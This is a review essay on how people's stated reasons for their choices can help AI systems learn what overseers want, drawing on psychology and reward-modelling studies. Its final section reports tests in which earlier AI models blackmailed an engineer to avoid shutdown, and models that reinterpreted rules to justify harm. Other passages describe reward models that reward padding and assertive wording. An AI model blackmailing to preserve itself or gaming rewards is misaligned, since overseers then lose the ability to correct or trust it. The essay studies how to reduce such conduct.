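People like to explain actions by goals. When they evaluate explanations of why Fred went to a restaurant, they prefer "Fred was hungry" to "Fred had money in his pocket". McClure and Hilton found that people prefer the goal alone for ordinary actions, but give more weight to what made the action possible if it was unlikely. Kashima and colleagues found that people favour desires over beliefs, and leave beliefs unexplained when they seem obvious.

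A goal such as storing the toys also shows the learner when extra size stops mattering. But the learner can use the goal to identify the right boxes only if it knows how big the toys are, and the overseer may consider their size too obvious to mention. The stated goal must also be the one that guided the choice, and people may not always know which goal did.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

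In two experiments published in 1993, McGill and Klein tested when people reason contrastively and when they reason counterfactually. When nobody had suggested a cause, people were more likely to compare the event with cases in which it did not happen and look for distinctive features. When asked to evaluate a particular cause, they were more likely to consider whether the event would have happened without it. So "Why did you choose this box?" tends to prompt contrastive thinking, while "Did its size matter?" can prompt counterfactual thinking. An interface can prompt both by asking the open question first and then asking about features the overseer didn't mention.

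Hilton points out another effect of wording. Suppose Paul helps almost everyone, and almost everyone helps Linda, but Paul has hardly ever helped her before. If he helps her today, people explain this by something about the occasion, because that is what has changed. But if asked what Paul is like, they would probably say he is helpful. People explain an event by what distinguishes it from other cases, but they describe a person's character by what that person's actions have in common.

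An objective is more like a character trait than the cause of one event. An overseer who wants every box to have a lid may never mention lids when explaining individual choices, but might mention them if asked "What do you look for in a box?" Hilton's evidence concerns judgments about other people, so this remains to be tested for people's own preferences.

The answer format also matters. In some studies, participants explained events such as John laughing at a comedian, where the cause could be John, the comedian, the occasion or some combination of these. When researchers listed every combination as an option, 61% of answers in one study and 48% in another cited a combination. When participants had to write combinations out themselves, the figures were 35% and 37%. Different studies used the two formats, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a learner has more reason to treat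 an omission as meaningful when the overseer has gone through a list of options than when the overseer has typed a sentence.

The purpose of an explanation also affects its form. In Sumers and colleagues' experiment, people advising mushroom-picking tourists stated general values more often when the tourists would later visit unseen patches. Telling overseers that the system will face new cases might therefore lead them to say what they want in general. But the advisers chose their messages from menus, so the experiment doesn't show what people would say in their own words.

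### Time and effort

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) argues for contrastive explanations partly on the grounds that they are easier to give. Someone explaining why a picture shows a crow could list its beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone explaining why it shows a crow rather than a magpie can mention only differences, such as the magpie's white markings, and doesn't need to know the other causes. Miller bases this argument on how much a speaker has to know and say, and did not measure how long people take to give each kind of explanation.

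A factual explanation can be as short as a contrastive one if one reason is enough, but a complete factual explanation is much longer. Even contrastive explanations become tiring if the overseer has to go through every difference, as Peng and colleagues found in their mushroom study.

How long it takes someone to give a counterfactual explanation depends on who invents the case. In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's study of film reviews, people took minutes to write one out. Answering "Would you still want it without a lid?" should take only seconds, but someone else must first think to ask about the lid.

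## Whether stated reasons match what people want

An overseer can sincerely give a reason that doesn't reflect what they want. Suppose someone would take a red box of any size, but thinks of themselves as practical and explains a choice by saying "because it is larger". The learner then gives more weight to the wrong candidate objective, and would have done better with no explanation.

### Reasons people could not have observed

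The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, the psychologists asked 52 passers-by to judge which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

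In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

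Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a response by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering what produced it. A fine knit, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their position on the table. This would explain why people who only heard descriptions of several of the experiments made predictions much like the participants' mistaken reports.

A learner can infer little from a plausible reason if people would give it regardless of what they want. In the earlier example, hearing "because it is larger" multiplied the odds of the size objective over the colour objective by about twelve. Suppose that half the time, overseers say this simply because it sounds sensible. An overseer who wants size then has a 96% chance of saying it, and one who wants red has a 54% chance, so hearing it should multiply the odds by only 1.8. A learner that still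 multiplies them by twelve will be far too confident.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They looked for situations where people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people often failed too. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have given reasons that were true but incomplete, since a student might have needed both the word pair and Tide's fame to think of it.

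The stocking experiment is also about what caused a choice, which can differ from what the person wants. Someone who says they chose a pair for its finer knit is wrong about the cause but may well want a fine knit. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

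The damage such a reason does therefore depends on how the learner uses it. A learner that treats "it has a finer knit" as a description of good stockings may learn something true. But a method such as ReCouPLe could mistake position for knit, just as it could mistake colour for size when both boxes are equally large.

### Defending a choice they did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give false reasons, which a choice between identical stockings can't do. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

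Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes swaps they identified, or may have identified, afterwards. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Independent raters judged the explanations after swaps to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those after ordinary choices. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so they had clearly invented those reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn, so their explanations still partly reflected that choice.

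The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. Participants detected at most a third of the switches overall, and at most half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with the kind of work people do to train chatbots. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. The table shows what they wrote.

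| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either answer in particular | 35.5% |

One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's association with the morning star to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, yet the participant praised it as specific and accurate. However, when participants didn't report a swap and gave a specific justification, 62% of those justifications fitted the original choice. People who don't object to a swap may still remember why they chose as they did. Wu also cites research on pupil size suggesting that some people notice swaps without reporting them.

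The 91% probably overstates the problem for ordinary labelling, because the justification page showed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both on screen. Language models also sorted the justifications, although Wu checked the results by hand. The large share of vague comments is a separate problem, because "good response, I like it" would give a learner no information even without a swap.

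Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students rated several strawberry jams, and those who first analysed why they liked or disliked them agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. The experts' ratings needn't match what a student wants, but a learner can't assume that an overseer's judgement would be the same without the request for reasons. Wu notes that choice blindness can also have lasting effects. In earlier studies, swapping the face people had chosen for another influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions.

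### When people do know what they want

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

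To test whether participants knew anything an outsider couldn't infer, the researchers showed other people the same choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The table gives the average correlation with the best-fitting weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Choices | Participants' own reports | Own reports, excluding people who used one attribute | Observers' guesses |
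|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Participants did better than the observers, which contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that people's reports are generally no more accurate than an outsider's guesses. The results also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiment to 147 decision scientists and others in the field, whose predictions averaged 0.44. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that earlier studies had typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. Morris and colleagues argue that many earlier studies underestimated the accuracy of people's reports by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their own participants did so, while the rest used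 shortcuts such as considering a single attribute.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with 17% expected by chance. So an overseer may know that both price and size matter but not whether a low price could make up for a small size.

These conditions favoured self-knowledge because the screen showed every attribute's name and value, and the researchers had told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. An overseer comparing two essays has no such list. Participants also reported the general weight they gave each attribute after 100 choices, rather than a reason for each choice. Their reports are therefore more direct evidence for asking overseers what they value than for asking them why they made a particular choice.

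The accuracy of people's stated reasons ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures, including reasoning ability and self-rated insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate, so a learner can't use an overseer's confidence in their own insight to judge how far to trust their reasons.

### Which form suffers most

Counterfactual explanations could be the least reliable, because they ask people to predict their own reactions and people sometimes get this wrong. Of Johansson and colleagues' participants who noticed no swaps, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the photographs. But this is a prediction about attention, so it may be weak evidence about whether people can predict what they would want.

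One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments comes closer to comparing forms of explanation. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have, and their answers were extremely close to the first group's.

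The first group said what had mattered, as in a factual explanation, and the second gave a counterfactual. Both groups made the same mistake, probably because they relied on the same theory about what makes a story moving. The experiment gives no reason to rank one form of explanation above the other, although it concerned emotional reactions rather than choices.

The evidence on contrastive explanations is less direct. Participants in the choice blindness studies explained their choices with only one option in front of them, so the studies didn't test whether showing both would help. Seeing both options would make a swap easier to notice, but it would also show people more differences they could cite as plausible reasons, whether or not those differences had influenced their choice.

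The forms differ in how easily a learner can detect a false reason. If two pairs of stockings are identical, the learner can show that a contrastive reason such as "This pair has a finer knit than that one" is false, whereas "I chose it for its fine knit" could pass unnoticed. This advantage largely disappears with two essays that differ in dozens of ways, because a false contrastive reason will usually cite a real difference. A counterfactual is easier to test, because the learner can present the imagined case and see what the overseer chooses.

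### Checking a reason with another choice

A learner can use the same test for other forms of explanation. If an overseer says they chose the large red box because it is larger, the learner can offer a large blue box and a small red one. The overseer only has to choose again and doesn't need to know what caused the first choice. If they pick the small red box, the learner has reason to doubt the explanation.

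A mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong, because position or tiredness can affect the second choice too. The learner should vary the position of the options and, given Wilson and Schooler's result, collect some choices without asking for reasons. It also needs to produce the edited case, which is harder for essays than for boxes.

A learner could check a sample of each overseer's reasons and use the results to decide how much to trust the rest, since checking every reason would use up much of the time that explanations should save. In the formula that Basu and colleagues use for stated reasons, this would mean estimating the reliability k separately for each person. Morris and colleagues' participants differed widely, which suggests that this would be worth doing.

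### Letting the overseer correct the learner

The learner can also explain its current understanding and ask the overseer whether it is right. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), call their version REVEALE. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never show a dog on its own. The intended objective is "stop for pedestrians or dogs", but the data also fit others, including "stop for pedestrians", "stop for pedestrians with dogs" and "stop for any object".

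REVEALE starts from ranked examples of behaviour and works as follows:

1. The learner finds the most probable objective given the rankings.
2. A human tester selects situations from the training data, such as a person walking a dog, and asks the learner to explain the score it gives each one.
3. The learner states the score and how much each feature contributed to it. The tester approves or rejects this explanation.
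4. After a rejection, the learner shows an explanation based on another candidate objective, and the tester picks the one closer to the correct reasoning. A tester who can supply the exact contributions may do so instead.
5. The learner updates the candidate objectives and repeats the process until it passes every test.

If the explanation for a person walking a dog gives the dog almost no weight, the tester can see the problem without having to foresee that the car might meet a dog with no person nearby.

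Mahmud and colleagues analyse how much this feedback can rule out when the score is a weighted sum of features. One kind of explanation shows how the score would change if each feature increased slightly. In a weighted sum, these changes are the weights themselves, so a single correct explanation from the tester would reveal the whole objective. If the tester only chooses between two randomly generated explanations, each choice halves the remaining set of objectives on average. Removing a share x of the candidates then takes

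number of choices = log₂(1 / (1 − x))

or about seven choices to remove 99%. The explanations that a learner actually produces are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

Saliency maps work less well because they omit whether each weight is positive or negative. Even a perfect map therefore leaves up to 2ᵈ candidates for d features. The table shows the average reward (higher is better) in five simulated tasks after training on rankings alone and after adding choices between explanations.

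| Task | Rankings alone | With signed explanations | With saliency maps | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe, comfortable route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins and avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

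Signed explanations brought the learner close to the best possible result in four of the five tasks. Adding more rankings could not have done this, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples for the simpler objectives and 1,024 for the others. Saliency maps made results much worse in the dog task, where they showed that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them.

The analysis assumes that every answer from the tester is correct, and Mahmud and colleagues report no study with human testers. In the version for weighted sums, a wrong answer could permanently rule out the intended objective, because that version eliminates any objective that conflicts with an answer. A tester may also approve an explanation because it sounds sensible, even if it doesn't describe what they want.

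### Asking about the features in doubt

A narrower approach is to tell the overseer which features the learner is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to carrying coffee. The task is the same as in their *Asking Smarter Questions*, but the robot asks for new demonstrations instead of comparisons. If the person neglects the distance from a laptop in the first demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

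The method relies on people keeping a feature fairly constant when they are trying to control it. For each feature, the robot measures how much it varies in the demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that either pursues or ignores the feature. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the original ones for everything else.

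In simulations where the original demonstrations neglected one feature, this method learned better objectives than asking about random features did. Merker and colleagues then tested it with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. They measured how much the quality of the learned objective changed, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst available behaviour to the best.

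Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. These differences were statistically significant but small, and they depended on the robot giving extra weight to the named feature when it used the demonstrations. Without that weight, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what the person had been paying attention to, not from clearly better demonstrations.

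Watching the robot's attempt gave participants something to contrast with what they wanted, but they often misidentified the feature that the robot had misunderstood. When the robot named the feature, most said they concentrated on it, but naming it did not significantly reduce their workload. Five participants preferred one kind of guidance, five preferred the other, and two preferred none.

The researchers had told participants what the robot should achieve, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore shows that a question can direct people's attention, but it doesn't show that a question helps people who are mistaken about what they want.

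### Allowing for mistaken beliefs

An overseer may know exactly what they want but misjudge what the AI is doing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should model these mistakes. They cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A learner with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could infer that grasping is good, instead of learning to place the hand in front of the ball.

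In their model, the overseer scores what they believe they are seeing:

score = sum over features of (amount the overseer believes is present × value of the feature)

If the learner knows these beliefs, it can infer the values from the scores. Some ambiguity remains if a feature never appears in the overseer's beliefs. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security vulnerability. The learner then can't infer from the scores how the person values vulnerabilities, and could even conclude that vulnerabilities are good.

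Adding a piece of code whose vulnerability the person does notice solves the problem. Suppose that working code earns two points and a vulnerability loses five. The person gives −3 to the working code with the vulnerability they noticed and +2 to the working code with the one they missed. A learner that is told which one they noticed can subtract the two scores and recover the five-point penalty. A learner that treats both as noticed has to fit two different scores to code with the same features, and its best fit is a penalty of 2.5 points, half the true figure.

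More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the overseer believes they have seen can produce every combination that could really occur. The proof requires the learner to know the overseer's beliefs, or to have a model flexible enough to represent them. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from large AI models trained on broad data, but have not tested this.

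Their theory doesn't cover explanations, but an explanation could supply some of the missing information about beliefs. Suppose an overseer approves vulnerable code "because it is secure". The reason is false about the code, but a learner that can detect the vulnerability could still conclude that the overseer wants secure code. Without the reason, the approval would have counted in favour of the vulnerability.

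## Whether explanations help language models learn what is wanted

Most of the controlled evidence on explanations comes from tasks in which researchers chose a few features in advance, such as a mushroom's colour or a cube's size. Written answers have no agreed list of features. Two replies to a medical question may differ in accuracy, tone, length, caution and much else, and two readers would list different features. This makes it hard to apply methods that swap unmentioned features or compare options feature by feature to text.

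Language models may need less help than the robots in those experiments to identify what an overseer's reason refers to. ReCouPLe's network had to learn from comparisons what "larger" looks like, whereas a language model has already been trained on many uses of words such as "polite" and "accurate".

### The causal argument for short reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as a problem of cause and effect. A prompt with two answers is like a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice is the outcome. The learner has to predict choices between answers that nobody has compared. They prove that it can do so under certain conditions, three of which are often in doubt:

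- People's own purposes don't affect which prompts and answers they see.
- Some set of underlying features captures everything about the texts that affects the score.
- Every combination of those features can occur in the data.

To see what happens when some combinations of features are rare, they used AI answers rated separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined an objective that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons, varying how closely the two features went together.

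| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when each answer is better on one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary data. Accuracy on similar comparisons hardly reveals the problem. Only comparisons in which each answer is better on one feature show how the overseer trades the two off, and these become rare as the correlation ρ rises. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, their share is

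share of informative comparisons = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives 50% when the features are unrelated, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose that people give a short reason with each choice. A reason such as "It follows the instructions more closely" points the learner to a relevant feature without anyone first having to list them all. They would ask for reasons mainly where the learner is least sure which features a text has. Their targeted interventions would then show how much each feature counts.

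People's reasons for their choices could also reveal their purposes. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and are more likely to prefer technical answers. If the training data doesn't show who made each choice, a model may learn that technical answers are better for everyone.

The proposal, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test, assumes that the reasons are true and that the learner can recognise the features they mention. Another of their experiments suggests that giving a model the judge's purpose does not make up for a lack of training examples of that judge on similar prompts. They gave reward models each judge's purpose, which was to find either helpful or harmless answers. When the training data paired each type of judge with only one type of prompt, the models predicted choices on the other type with 54% to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

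### Reasons written by people

The most direct test with human reasons is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared AI answers and explained their preferences in their own words. The language model GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones. The reward model was itself a language model, which listed its reasons before choosing an answer. In training it received

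reward = (1 if its choice matches the person's, otherwise 0) × agreement with the person's reasons

Agreement is higher when the model finds more of the person's points and puts them near the top of its list. Another language model matches the model's reasons to the person's points, counting each reason only once so that a vague one can't match several points. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same models with a reward only for the right choice.

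| Model size (parameters) | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | Choice | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion | Choice and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion | Choice | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion | Choice and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring responses for their style, and JudgeBench tests difficult knowledge and reasoning. A chatbot trained with the larger reward model also benefited, with its score rising from 62.0% to 69.1% in creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts.

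The human reasons were largely contrastive, and some were unusually complete. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotator preferred the second answer because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but also noted that the second left out a required idea. The explanation "because it is larger" omits this kind of point against the chosen option when an overseer likes a box's size but dislikes its colour. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer for its formatting and emoji, and gave none of the annotator's four points.

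Rewarding models only for their choices made their reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas rewarding human reasons as well reduced it to less than 0.1%. Such one-sided praise has the form of a factual explanation. However, the models' reasons also became vaguer, so the change in form may not have caused the harm.

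Some of the improvement may come from the more detailed reward rather than the content of the reasons. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the reward depends only on the choice, all the attempts that choose correctly receive the same reward, and the model can't learn which was better. Grading the reasons gives these attempts different rewards. Training on reasons taken from other comparisons would show how much of the improvement comes from the more detailed reward.

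### Reasons written by machines

Human reasons are expensive, so other researchers have language models write them. In Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, a language model sees two answers and the human choice, and explains why the chosen answer is better. This is a contrastive explanation. The chatbot then trains on both the choice and the explanation:

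total loss = preference loss + γ × explanation loss

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimization. The explanation loss is low when the chatbot gives the explanation a high probability after being told which answer won. γ sets how much the explanation loss counts.

Adding explanations let the chatbot reach the same performance with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, explanations raised the chatbot's win rate against the original by 8 to 9% over training on choices alone. When the explanations mentioned conciseness, the chatbot's answers became much shorter, which suggests that it learned from the content of the explanations.

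But the model that wrote the explanations was shown only which answer had won. Its reasons are guesses about what people usually value, much like the plausible reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. They may work well when the overseer has ordinary tastes but mislead the learner when the overseer's tastes are unusual.

Just and colleagues also analyse when a reason should help. They measure how much information the reason adds about the preference beyond what the prompt and answers provide. It adds the most when it strongly predicts the preference and predictions from the answers alone tend to be biased. However, the analysis concerns a learner that sees the reason before predicting the choice, whereas their chatbot learns to produce the reason after being told the choice.

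Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, hide the human choice from the model that writes the reasons. The process has four steps:

1. A large language model lists the differences between two answers, quotes the relevant passages and labels each difference as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria without seeing the full answers again.
3. It judges both answers by each criterion.
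4. It picks a winner, and the researchers discard the example if the human choice was different.

A smaller model with eight billion parameters first learned to imitate this process. Further training rewarded it either for correct choices alone or for correct choices backed by the large model's reasons. The last column shows how often it chose correctly without giving those reasons.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right choice without the reference reasons |
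|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for choices | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Imitation, then reward for choices and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding choices alone improved accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style can mislead. A reward model that had learned to rely on spurious features would show this pattern.

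Labelling some differences immaterial also means the learner doesn't have to treat the explanation as exhaustive, because it is told what didn't matter. But these labels didn't come from the people who made the choices. Chen and colleagues instructed the large model to treat length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the user had asked for them. If an overseer chose an answer only because it was short, the process would either discard that example or attribute the choice to something else.

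### Testing a reason by editing the answer

A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any choice. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test such reasons by experiment. They train a language model, the explainer, to say why a reward model scored one answer above another. It might say that the reward model favours explanations broken into ordered steps. Another language model then makes two edits:

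- It adds or strengthens the stated property in the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score.
- It removes or weakens the property in the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score.

A reason passes only if both scores move as expected. The explainer first learns to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. It then trains on pairs of reason sets, one of reasons that passed and one of reasons that didn't, and learns to produce the first kind. The table gives the best result on the reward model FsfairX, based on 300 pairs of answers and three reasons for each.

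| Source of the reasons | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Passed both | Predicted the reward model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer after imitation | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

On two other reward models, the best explainers' reasons passed both edits 41% and 45% of the time. As a rough comparison, 25% of reasons would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other.

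The trained explainer's reasons correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time (last column), yet more than half of them failed the editing test. A reason can therefore predict the preferred answer without describing why it was preferred. For example, if someone chooses boxes by size, "it is red" still predicts every choice of a large red box over a small blue one. Some failures may be due to the edits, because a language model asked to change one property often changes others too, as Reber and colleagues found.

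This supports testing stated reasons in general, since sounding right and predicting the choice are both weak evidence that a reason is true. He and colleagues explain a reward model, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to people. A reward model can rescore thousands of edited answers, but a person would have to read each one and might judge it differently when tired. A reason that passes the test also shows only what the reward model rewards, which may not be what the overseer wants.

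He and colleagues used this gap. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six properties that one reward model seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, polished wording and assertive phrasing. They added these properties to rejected answers and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better answers. This resembles counterfactually augmented data, except that the edits change a spurious feature without changing which answer is better.

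| Reward model | Accuracy before | After ordinary comparisons | After edited comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The scores come from RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks. Both kinds of training used the same number of comparisons, so the edits account for at most three extra points. A language model did most of the sorting that classed the six properties as spurious, so the overseers' views entered only through their original choices.

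### Teaching the principle behind the cases

Developers also give language models reasons that don't explain anyone's choice between two answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that avoided the unethical option. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethical considerations.

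| Additional training | Rate of misconduct in three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the tests. This training worked as well as 28 times as much material that resembled the tests, and it produced better behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Separately, training on documents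 about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These results support teaching reasons, but they are only indirect evidence about factual, contrastive and counterfactual explanations. No overseer chose between two answers and explained the choice. Claude wrote the reasons from general principles, and Kutasov and colleagues did not vary their form. A single reply about a dilemma may state what matters, compare the options and imagine consequences. The advice conversations also differed from the other training data in their situations and in the care taken over each reply, so the efficiency can't all be attributed to the reasons. The fall from 15% to 3% is a cleaner comparison because the dilemmas were of the same kind.

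In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report an experiment closer to the box example. They trained two copies of a language model on the same preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, which fit a liking for either affordable things or American things. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each copy generalized in line with the explanation in its documents, with the first preferring affordable options in areas such as art and transport and the second expressing more pro-American opinions.

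Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this effect is fragile. Their models assigned ships to trade routes after reading documents that supported either following a charter of rules or maximising profit. When the later training examples fitted both motives, the model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that clearly favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

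Whether that is a failure depends on where the 164 examples came from. If they show what the overseer wants, the model was right to follow them, because no other example distinguished the two motives. If they are labelling mistakes, a 2% error rate was enough to override 190 million tokens of explanation. In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

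Baines and colleagues also tested two charter rules that the later training never demonstrated. Reading about the charter raised one model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%, but another's only from 26% to 37%. The benefit was even smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. Explanations may therefore work best alongside examples, and an overseer who explains each choice would supply both.

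Evidence is mixed on whether rules need explanations. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with the same rules plus explanations, and with a version of equal length that added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. In one model, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

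Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also trained models on five rules with either no reasons, the constitution's reason for each, or reasons based on American interests. The versions differed little in tests of honesty and misconduct. One reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and a more natural reason might have worked better. When asked to explain their choices between products, the models cited whichever reason they had been taught, even though it had made little difference in the other tests.
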